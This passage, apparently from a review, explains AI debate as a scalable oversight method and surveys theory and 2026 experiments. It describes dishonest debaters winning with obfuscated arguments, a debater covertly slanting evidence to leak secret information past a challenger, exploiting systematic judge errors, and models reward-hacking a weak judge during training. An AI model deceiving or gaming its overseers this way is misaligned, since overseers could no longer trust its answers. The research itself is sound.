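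Many conclusions depend on weighing several pieces of evidence, but a debate follows only one line of argument. One model could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. For instance, an objection that a company's report plays down a lawsuit could narrow to a dispute about the chance of losing, and then about how one earlier ruling applies. Irving and colleagues thought this would work when the judge can combine the pieces by a simple operation such as addition, but weren't sure it would work in general.

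Some questions are too hard for the models, or would take too long to debate. The judge should therefore reward a model for answering "I don't know", but only if the model can defend that answer against its opponent. Otherwise a model could avoid losing by claiming that nobody can know anything for certain.

### How obfuscated arguments emerged

The next step was to try debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described the aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the people evaluating them are not experts themselves. The later *Debate update* (2020), by Barnes and Christiano, covers tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

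| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states separate claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Said something ambiguous and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen how the debate went on |
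| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |

They also changed how probabilities are scored. If an honest debater says something has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better 98% of the time, so rewarding whoever looks better would teach models to exaggerate. The new rule scores debaters by how accurate their probabilities are, and it heavily penalizes overconfidence in the other 2% of cases.

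After these repairs, dishonest debaters could still win with an obfuscated argument, a long, plausible, false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all necessary, and one is false. The honest debater knows from its own reasoning that the conclusion is wrong, but can't tell which step is false. Repeatedly halving the argument no longer helps, because the honest debater would have to guess which half contains the flaw about ten times in a row, and the chance of guessing right every time is roughly one in a thousand.

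The judge could check steps at random, but 100 checks would have only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and she would need 950 for a 95% chance. She can't reject all long arguments either, because in another debate all 1,000 steps may be true while a dishonest opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. If she considered the two situations equally likely and found nothing wrong in 100 steps, she should be only 53% confident that the argument is sound.

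Barnes and Christiano described a recipe for building obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, but would have about a 50% chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. After ten such sub-claims, about five are likely to be false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything. Each sub-claim sounds like something an honest debater would say. As far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

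Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who denies that it has prime factors can pick some number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to find the factors. They didn't think this trick would succeed, because an honest debater could probably explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

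An expert often knows an answer through concepts and intuitions that come from long experience. To convince a layperson, she has to replace these with an explicit argument, which can be very long and quite unlike her own reasoning. One honest argument in the physics debates had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge would have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on some individual points.

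Researchers originally hoped that debaters could establish an enormous argument by showing a judge a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a complexity class similar to NP in which the checker may also use random spot checks. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to work through, but not with arguments too long for the models.

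### Keeping the work manageable for both sides

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for debate rules that limit the work of both the judge and the honest debater. They wanted the honest debater to need little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the number of human verdicts not to grow with the length of the work, so that people could supervise the writing of a long contract by judging only a fixed number of sentences.

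In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes out every step of its reasoning, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This requires a complete written argument that people could check given enough time, and both models must accurately predict what a person would say about any step. If both conditions hold, the challenger can find a single false step among 1,000 by checking them all. The protocol therefore solves the problem of obfuscated arguments only when the debaters can check every step themselves.

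Theorists had already shown that a weak checker can verify the work of one very powerful machine, but their methods require a mathematically precise definition of the problem. The methods fail if part of the problem is a black box, which the checker can query but not look inside. Human judgement is such a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues overcame this limitation by making two models compete.

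Another protocol allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher asks the proposer whether caffeine helps students learn and tells it to exclude studies with clear flaws. The proposer leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. If the challenger objects, human raters examine the study. The proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the challenger wins.

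If nobody objects, the study has a 75% chance of being counted as flawed. Each model picks a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.8 and 0.5 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. The study counts as flawed if the result is below 0.75, as it is here. As long as one model picks at random without knowing the other's number, neither can control the result, even if the proposer is dishonest.

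The theorem for this protocol guarantees that an honest proposer with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time, and that a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest challenger. If developers ran 101 debates and took the majority verdict, they would get the right answer about 98% of the time.

The number of human verdicts required grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in people's verdicts can change the final answer. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if people approve all 1,000 of its steps. If the chance of approval for each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that they approve all of them falls from 100% to 37%. The second drop is about 632 times the first, so K is at least 632. Having people check all 1,000 steps would take far fewer verdicts than debate.

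The number of verdicts is fixed, but it can be large even when K is small. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the raters would have to give about 20 million verdicts to settle one objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants in a version of the proof that a computer can check, and presumably neither set was meant for practical use.

The theorem allows people's verdicts to vary at random but not to be systematically wrong. If most people overlook a certain flaw in caffeine studies, the protocol treats their verdict as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when judges are wrong about some questions. They also assumed that self-play would train models to use the winning strategies. After training, the models would still debate, but without a person. Users would trust the proposer's answer unless the challenger objected.

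### Arguments that can survive a few errors

An argument is easier to check if its conclusion can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least 100 of 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to fail, then when it does fail, checking one random step has at least a 10% chance of finding an error, and checking 44 has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. Later repairs to debate build on this idea.

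According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, earlier protocols that break a problem into simpler parts let a dishonest debater make an argument that takes little computation to produce but much more to answer. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and others published in 2025, a prover breaks its claim into sub-claims and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The estimator therefore doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false. If the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't overturn the conclusion, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses.

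*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) pointed out two limits of that guarantee. The guarantee applies on average, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. And for every dishonest strategy, some honest strategy beats it, but that honest strategy may depend on the dishonest one in complicated ways, which could make it hard to learn.

Their own protocol removes both limits for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and the proposer says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from the two-thirds then has at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of being misreported. With 16 independent picks, the chance of finding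 at least one misreported paper is at least about 99%, even if the challenger doesn't know beforehand which ones they are.

If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper would be enough to reverse the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, the challenger can skip that search and show that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer then loses. The 1,000-step argument with one false step also fails this test because every step is necessary.

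Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, the inverse of the challenger's chance of picking a false sub-claim. It is 4 in the example with two-thirds of the papers and 1,000 in the argument that needs every step. A sub-claim may need its own argument. If these arguments go d levels deep, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 300 debates would catch the false claim 99% of the time. Checking everything instead would mean examining about 970,000 points if each claim had 99 sub-claims.

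Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever its opponent does, if the honest proposer can find a stable argument and answer each sub-claim correctly. But an honest proposer with a true claim and only a fragile argument loses. Many mathematical proofs are fragile, because one false step can invalidate the conclusion. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to require stable arguments when the steps depend on imprecise human judgement. That seems right for the social science research they discuss, but the requirement excludes some of the questions where people most need help.

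They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, assuming nothing about how people judge. The challenger and judge together must query human judgement a number of times proportional to ρ^d, where a query can be a real verdict or a model's prediction of one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, also studies query complexity, or how many such queries a method must make, and examines how much human input reliable oversight needs.

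### A correct verdict with a hidden slant

Even if the right side wins, the winner can usually choose among several true arguments, and may choose for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

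Correct answers can reveal such information even when the model doesn't deliberately slant them. Suppose 40 entries in a long list meet some condition, 30 in one half of the list and 10 in the other. A model that searches at random and reports one correct entry will report one from the half with 30 75% of the time. Someone who had no idea which half that was could then be 75% sure it was the half the reported entry came from, and a second independent answer from the same half would make her 90% sure.

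Holland and colleagues proved that a debater can exploit this under the caffeine protocol by shifting each of its probability estimates slightly up or down, depending on the secret it wants to convey. If the shifts are small enough, the challenger doesn't object and the debater wins almost as often as before. The amount of information the debate reveals grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, so a shift half as large needs four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount. With the published constants and K = 1, a safe shift is less than 1/2,400, and the theorem guarantees that the debate reveals much only after millions of rounds.

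The theorem is about what someone could learn from the record of a debate, and it doesn't show that a judge would notice the slant or change her beliefs because of it. For evidence that slant can change beliefs, Holland and colleagues cite a separate 2026 paper, in which language models manipulated beliefs through their use of evidence without stating direct falsehoods. This possibility matters for someone like the cellist, whose choice may depend on what her helper emphasises.

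As a partial remedy, the challenger can look for a consistent lean across many rounds, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a deliberate lean. The smallest lean detectable across 100 rounds is about a tenth the size of the smallest detectable in one. This gives the judge more work, though, and a debater could still use a strategy that the check doesn't cover.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

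Most of this theory assumes that the models already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the theory therefore leaves out training. They also doubt that, as the PSPACE result suggests, a very capable AI system would surpass people mainly in raw computation. Its advantage may instead come from having learned things about the world that people haven't.

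Lechner and colleagues study a setting in which questions arrive one at a time. The proposer predicts an answer, the two models debate it, and the judge gives a verdict. The models are never given the correct answer, and are told only that the judge follows one rule from a certain set. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some problems, opponents can't learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating models make only a fixed number of mistakes. Presumably cooperating models can choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, which a model trying only to win has little reason to do. But the proof assumes that the models cooperate in order to answer correctly. Developers can't take that for granted, which is why Irving and colleagues made the models compete.

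Lechner and colleagues also showed that on some problems, models would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. If d = 20 and the judge is wrong in 10 of 1,000 debates (1%), the models could give around 200 wrong answers (20%), up to a constant factor, and longer training might never close the gap between the two error rates. In ordinary online learning, where the models see the correct answers apart from k errors, the best methods make only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. The d × k result is a worst case, and on many problems the judge's mistakes may do less harm.

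## Whether debates help people and weaker models judge correctly

Researchers need experiments to measure how often a judge is wrong, because a theorem can only show what follows from an assumed error rate, such as 1% of debates. The experiments need questions that researchers can answer and the judge can't. These are substitutes for the questions that matter most, which nobody can answer. In the experiments below, researchers told models to argue but did not train them on the judges' verdicts.

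### Three substitutes for a judge who cannot tell

In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts use an AI system to answer questions in a field such as medicine, and experts supply the correct answers. The help works if the non-experts' answers come close to the experts' and the non-experts have good reason to be confident in them. Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran question-answering experiments of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Sandwiching requires experts who know better than the system, so it can't show what happens when a system makes mistakes that the experts would miss too.

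Researchers can also hide a text from the judge. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Hiding the story deprives the judge of information but doesn't make the question hard, since she could have answered it herself with the story and enough time. By contrast, an engineer may have an AI system's whole reactor design in front of her and still be unable to tell whether it is safe.

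The third substitute uses a weaker model as the judge. It can judge thousands of debates cheaply, and experimenters can choose how much weaker it is than the debaters. But its mistakes may not resemble a person's, and its training data may include the answers. The gap in ability between two recent models may also be too small to represent the gap between a person and a far more capable system they supervise.

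### Why the comparison with consultancy can mislead

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy resembles RLHF in that the judge hears only one side. In most experiments the researchers assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, however much the consultants knew. If consultants chose their own answers and were right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy just because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer so often. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the consultant picks its own answer, so the comparison is fairer.

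Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. When Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, debate worked better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge, but used models as debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, and human judges did better than model judges.

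Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The judge was not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering the question alone. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, concluded from this history that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than better checking. A debater who has the story can quote the sentence that settles the question, and GopherCite gave the same kind of help without an opponent. If the judge already has the relevant text, a debater has to help the judge understand it, and the evidence that debate does this is much weaker.

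### Ten topics that few people know well

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges without hiding a text from them. They picked ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, black hole images and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated before judges who had no expertise in the topics and had agreed not to look anything up.

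Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't managed to. They then chose between two more specific ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In this example, one debater pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants then answered again.

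About half the participants started with the true general belief. Where the split was uneven, the researchers randomly dropped responses from the larger group. If nearly everyone had started out wrong, anything that made people doubt themselves would have seemed to help. Including people who started out right also let the researchers see how often a debate talked people out of the truth. But because the researchers constructed this mix, the results don't describe the public.

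The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but only 92 of them were in the main debate condition.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

The most encouraging result is that 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their minds after a debate, compared with 11% of those who had been right. Consultancy changed more minds, but about equally from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as it would if people tended to believe whichever consultant they got. It also raised people's confidence more than debate did.

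The final score of 57.6% is much less impressive, because 53 of 92 people chose correctly and guessing would give 46 on average. A group of 92 people guessing at random would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The judges' improvement over their first answers was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but those first answers were less accurate than chance and ten points below the consultancy group's. Debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy could easily be luck.

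Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing the question with others. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, though neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups, about 320 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The final 59% is clearly better than guessing, but the combined results suggest a gain of about ten points rather than sixteen.

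People who started with the false general belief still did worse than chance after the main debates, at 44%. This is surprising because a photograph of Concorde could settle the question, but the judges had no document to check when two confident debaters contradicted each other about facts. Word-for-word quotations from reliable sources might have helped them more than extra rounds of argument.

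The task may also have been too easy, since each question depended on only a few facts and a dishonest debater could not build an obfuscated argument. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists in the topics checked them. They counted as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

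Developers might get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 brought accuracy to 75% but left only 28% of the verdicts. Using this filter in training would be risky, because consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate, and an agent could learn to do the same.

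### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

A debate would be more useful if it corrected a general misconception as well as the answer to one question. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for instance, the second question might be whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The researchers report that the benefit of debate transfers, citing a rise from 50.6% to 58.4% with p = 1.0.

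A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from chance if there were no real effect, so a value of 1.0 provides no evidence of transfer. The value is so high partly because the researchers raised their p-values to account for the number of tests they ran, and adjusted values are capped at 1. The unadjusted value would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence. The researchers' margin of error for the final score ran from 49% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing.

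The two percentages also come from different questions, so some of the rise could reflect the final questions being easier. The researchers noted that people did almost equally well whether or not the final question was the one debated. But the margin of error on that comparison was about 14 points either way, nearly as large as the whole gain in the main condition, so the data are also consistent with debate giving no benefit on questions that weren't debated. If the true score on related questions is 58.4%, a study would need about 270 people, three times as many, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

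### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges, but these already knew many of the answers, which was mostly not a problem with the human judges. To create judges with misconceptions, the researchers instructed a model to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, and its last column averages over both kinds of belief. An asterisk marks a significant change.

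| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Debate helped some judges and made no clear difference to others. Accuracy fell most for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with no assigned belief, from 72.3% without debate to 47.5% with it.

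The assigned beliefs are a doubtful substitute for real misconceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% when it was not told what to believe. When told to hold the false belief, it scored only 13% before the debate and 8% after. Judges were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if they met strong reasons. A judge that stayed wrong may have been unpersuaded, or it may have kept to the assigned view because it was told to.

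Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too far below it. This explanation doesn't fit the human judges well, because the gap was presumably largest for them and they still benefited. A simpler explanation for most of the stronger models is that they had little room to improve. A judge that is right 92% of the time before a debate has few wrong answers to correct and could be talked out of many right ones.

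### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at why debate helps some model judges and not others. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and the researchers checked its verdicts against hidden tests or a known solution. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

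The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Accuracy can make a lenient judge look better than it is. If 80 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 44% because it identified none of the wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
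|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For example, if the critic named an input that would break a program, the judge worked through that input. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less themselves when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its assessment instead.

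Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to separate these explanations. The first pair's result depended partly on how the judge's instruction was worded, since a simpler one cut the gain to 7.3 points.

The gain came mostly from approving fewer wrong solutions, and approving them is the mistake that does the most harm in training. In the successful pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. If a judge approved 90% of right answers but 95% of wrong answers in a certain style, a reduction of that size would make it approve right answers more often than those wrong ones. But the measured reduction is an average over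 ordinary wrong solutions, and an agent may learn to exploit the style where the critic helps least.

Replies and counter-replies added almost nothing. When judges in the successful pairs saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, they gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. The benefit therefore came from a single critique, like those from CriticGPT, rather than from debate. This may not hold for weaker judges or in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra rounds helped a weakened judge more.

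Before relying on debate, developers could check whether the critic outperforms the judge on the task and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. The first check requires known answers. Where there are none, developers would have to assume that a critic that outperforms the judge at code also does so at, say, experimental design.

### Mediation instead of opposition

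If a weak judge can't follow a dispute between experts, the experts might settle it between themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models that disagree try to identify the crux, the premise or step of reasoning that divides them. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

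The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. Averaged over two pairs of models, two weak judges and three sets of questions, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Mediation | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

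Mediation beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, so two independent pieces of advice were more useful than an argument. Debate did no better than choosing between the two models' answers at random, which would score 50% because exactly one of the two models was right on each question. Trusting the better model would have been more accurate than mediation, but a developer would need to know which model that was.

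The judge contributed very little to mediation's success. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and across both pairs the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a weak judge can't spoil the result. But the judge also can't catch a mistake that both models make, which they call an agreement trap. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. Irving and colleagues made debaters compete so that developers wouldn't have to assume this.

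Mediation's advantage also depended on how weak the judge was. For one pair of models, mediation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Judges who can follow an argument seem to benefit from hearing both sides.

### Juries and errors that judges share

Debate can also fail when the judge is nearly always right. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

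Suppose a debate can narrow to any of 1,000 claims, and the judge is always wrong about the same 10. A dishonest debater that knows which 10 and can steer the debate to one of them will win almost every time, even though the judge is right about 99% of the claims. Random errors would be much less dangerous, because the debater couldn't predict them.

Now suppose there are three judges, each wrong about 1% of claims, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are, which happens for about 3 claims in 10,000. About a quarter of these debates would then contain a claim that the debater could exploit, compared with almost all of them when there is one judge. If the three judges are wrong about the same claims, however, the jury is no better than one judge.

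Real judges are likely to make both kinds of error. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* attributes systematic human error to idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats such errors as a weakness of debate, and looks for changes to the protocol that would partly compensate for them.

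Carro and colleagues tested juries by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 19-point gain looks better than the gain for individuals partly because the groups started so low.

Voting itself seems to have added about four points. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make unrelated errors, their majority is right 63% of the time, close to what the researchers found. Under the same assumptions, reaching 90% would take about 55 people. If they shared any errors, it would take more people or be impossible.

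Discussion did not clearly make human judges more accurate. In one experiment, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the question with two models that argued opposite sides, and the small gain in accuracy could have been due to chance.

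Using a jury of models may not improve accuracy if the jurors are too similar. When every juror was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, neither voting nor a larger panel helped significantly, and requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors tended to give in to the majority. Jurors told to hold the true belief gave up right answers more often than jurors told to hold the false belief adopted them (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three that didn't have to agree). This is some evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the jurors were assigned their beliefs and may not have defended them equally hard.

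Panels of seven that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when the jurors discussed the question. This supports the case for diversity, but the mixed jurors also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the researchers can't say which difference mattered. The example of three judges with unrelated errors depends on voting, which the researchers did not test in mixed panels.

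The debaters in these experiments also argued for statements the researchers had assigned, and did not know what the judges believed. They therefore could not steer a debate towards a claim that most of the judges would get wrong.

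## Training on debate: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

In those tests, the debaters followed instructions and were not trained on the verdicts. A model trained on the verdicts can learn which arguments win, which may make it better at exposing errors or at persuading the judge of errors that don't exist.

Researchers first tried training on debate with reading questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself. Judge models answered more accurately when they heard the trained debaters. Accuracy did not improve in the same way when the researchers trained consultants, models that try to persuade the judge without an opponent. One of the team said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the judge in an earlier study had believed consultants about 90% of the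 time. The team trained a better-calibrated judge for the new study, and debate still did better than consultancy.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half the time, and measured how well the judge chose between two answers. A developer who trains an agent on debate mainly wants the agent's own answers to improve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, measured whether they do. Zachary Kenton led the experiment with colleagues including Rohin Shah, who had co-written the 2022 statement of the Scalable Alignment Team's goal. They found that a weak judge's verdicts stayed useful much longer when a critic took part in training.

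### One model in two roles

A generator reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. A judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The generator and critic can reason before they write, but neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

The generator and the critic are the same model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. Each training step updates the model from its experience in both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which training never changes. When the judge tried the problems itself, it got about 67% right. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing because a company might well use its previous model to supervise the next one.

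The judge votes eight times, independently, on each debate. The generator's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest. If the generator wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward would turn it into the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, without changing which strategies win.

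For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in two other ways. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the solution. The other method used a program to check the final answer against the correct one. This verified reward gave a rough estimate of how well the model could do if it were always rewarded correctly.

Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research. A developer who had an answer key would simply train on it. The researchers used mathematics, which has one, so that they could hide the correct answers from the training and use them to measure what the training did.

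### Peak accuracy and what came after it

Each kind of training reached its highest accuracy on new problems at a different point:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with verified answers raised peak accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.1. The researchers therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.1 / 4.7), which is the gain possible with better rewards. Debate eliminated a much smaller share of the model's mistakes, reducing its error rate from 27.4% to 25.3%, or by about a thirteenth.

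The 45% is also uncertain, because there was only one run with verified answers. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its margin of error, the same two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is truly higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

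The researchers care more about what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer gets the baseline's 72.6% only by stopping training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires an answer key. Without one, the practical difference could be much larger than two points.

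To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are no better than guessing. If the judge approves TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

An invented example shows why the coefficient is a better warning sign than approval or even accuracy. Suppose that early in training, 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 54 of the right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.66. Later, 70 of 100 are right, and the judge approves 68 of those and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 64% to 92% and accuracy from 60% to 70%, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.29. The gap between a right answer's chance of approval and a wrong answer's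 has shrunk from 65 percentage points to 17, so there is little reason to expect further training to make the answers more accurate.

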